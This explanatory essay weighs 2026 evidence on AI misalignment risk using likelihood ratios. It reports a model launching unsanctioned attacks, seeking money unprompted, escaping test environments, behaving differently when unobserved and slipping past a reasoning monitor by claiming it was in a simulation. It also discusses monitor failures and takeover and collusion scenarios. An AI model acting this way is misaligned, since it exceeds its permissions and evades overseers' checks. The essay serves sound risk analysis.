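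These incidents show that AI systems sometimes do things their makers do not want. How strongly the incidents favour high concern depends on what else might have happened. This table uses invented figures to show how the comparison works.

| What an investigation might have found | Chance according to high concern | Chance according to low concern | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful attacks on real systems | 20% | 40% | 2 to 1 for low concern |
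| Reckless attacks without concealment | 60% | 55% | 1.1 to 1 for high concern |
| Attacks with concealment or separate goals | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 for high concern |

With these figures, Anthropic's finding favors neither camp by much. But someone with low concern who would have given reckless attacks only a 30% chance should treat them as 2 to 1 evidence for high concern. Barnett and colleagues can say that the recklessness had a precedent, because they had named reward hacking as a plausible risk and Anthropic is working to reduce it in training. They can also point out that people, too, talk themselves into believing whatever lets them carry on.

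A person with high concern can answer that an AI can be dangerous without hating people or even having a separate goal. During its exercise, Mythos 5 also looked for money, without being told to, so it could buy something it needed. That is far from seizing power, but it is a small example of the resource-seeking that worries Carlsmith and Bensinger.

The absence of concealment is some evidence for low concern, but it is limited because such an investigation might miss a model that successfully hid its intentions. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Studies of the model's internal workings also gave weak evidence that what it wrote sometimes differed from its internal state. Neither finding shows that it was deceiving anyone during the incident, and Anthropic has withdrawn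 its earlier confident statements about what the models believed.

Similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions. So a faulty connection doesn't explain every incident.

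Newer models have behaved more safely than older ones in some tests and less safely in others. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and related tests, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something seriously harmful about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

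### People notice failures and correct them

The fall from 80% to 30% is the kind of improvement that Barnett and colleagues expect. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, and has added pre-release tests for it. It told the affected organisations, published its findings and signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an independent investigation.

But people noticed some of these failures late. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search missed it. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted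 the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also had to correct its own explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, and it gave Congress a similar account that it later walked back, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The September assessment called the behaviour misaligned. People with low concern can say that the company corrected itself within two months, and those with high concern can say that it first blamed the setup.

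In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

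Low risk in July 2026 is good news, but it may not last. If the risk is low mainly because AI systems have limited capabilities, the same progress that supports the first premise will gradually remove that limit. Similarly, a toddler who can't reach the front door handle is safe from traffic, but that doesn't show that the toddler would stay inside once tall enough to open the door.

Anthropic's own rating of misalignment risk has risen. In 2025 it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic also went eleven months without noticing a gap in its safeguards against chemical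 and biological misuse, according to the commentary.

Anthropic's case for low risk also has many premises. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it has gone unnoticed, people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Some of these claims are backups for others, so one could be false without leading to disaster.

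The report gives four lines of evidence against unnoticed misalignment. It says that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". If each line independently halved the odds, odds of 1 to 4 (20%) would fall to 1 to 64 (about 1.5%). But the report also says that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If they do, the tests for hidden abilities and for alignment could both be falsely reassuring, and the lines of evidence would be less independent than they look.

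Safety in AI research depends on similar judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Governments have begun to respond too. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six AI companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

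Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), and most measures in one of them would not take effect for 18 months. AI companies are trying to influence such laws. Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported costly safety measures, including a strong state law in California, but accepted that it could have handled the draft better.

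The response is already stronger than in the Sable story. Kraus had argued that visible harm before superintelligence might lead governments to act, and governments are now at least considering action. But Soares's list required enough competence to solve the problem in time, and voluntary promises and unpassed bills do not yet show such competence. Adelstein had given a 60% chance to an alarming incident followed by a shutdown. The incidents of 2026 did not lead to a shutdown, but they were much less alarming than the kind of disaster he had in mind, so they are only slight evidence against his figure.

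### AI could permanently disempower humanity

Nothing that has happened tests this premise directly. Humanity's survival to the end of 2026 is hardly evidence, because most highly concerned people expected it too. If one person gave a 99% chance of surviving until then and another gave 99.99%, survival favors the second person's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 to 1. It is strong evidence only against someone who predicted a catastrophe before then.

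There is some evidence about the obstacles an AI would face. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and laboratories could stop a system like Sable from copying itself or starting a pandemic. AISI's result makes one of these defences look weaker, since two models got through a network designed according to good security practice. But a real company might have people watching who could cut the connection. An AI that broke in would still need to keep control of what it had gained while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to stop it.

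Defenders can use the same progress. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, told organisations to reassess their resilience in response to the result. How much damage a hostile system could do depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, but even a long run of successful attacks would not show that people could never recover.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of whether AI agents working inside those companies could start operating outside the companies' control. Evidence that they could do so would make a takeover more plausible, but it would not show whether people could regain control afterwards.

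Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might help people resist a hostile one, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to work together and exclude people. Anthropic reported no coordination in its four incidents, but each run involved one Claude model working alone. To learn which expectation is more realistic, researchers would have to give many agents a reason and an opportunity to work together against their supervisors, in a setting the agents did not recognise as a test.
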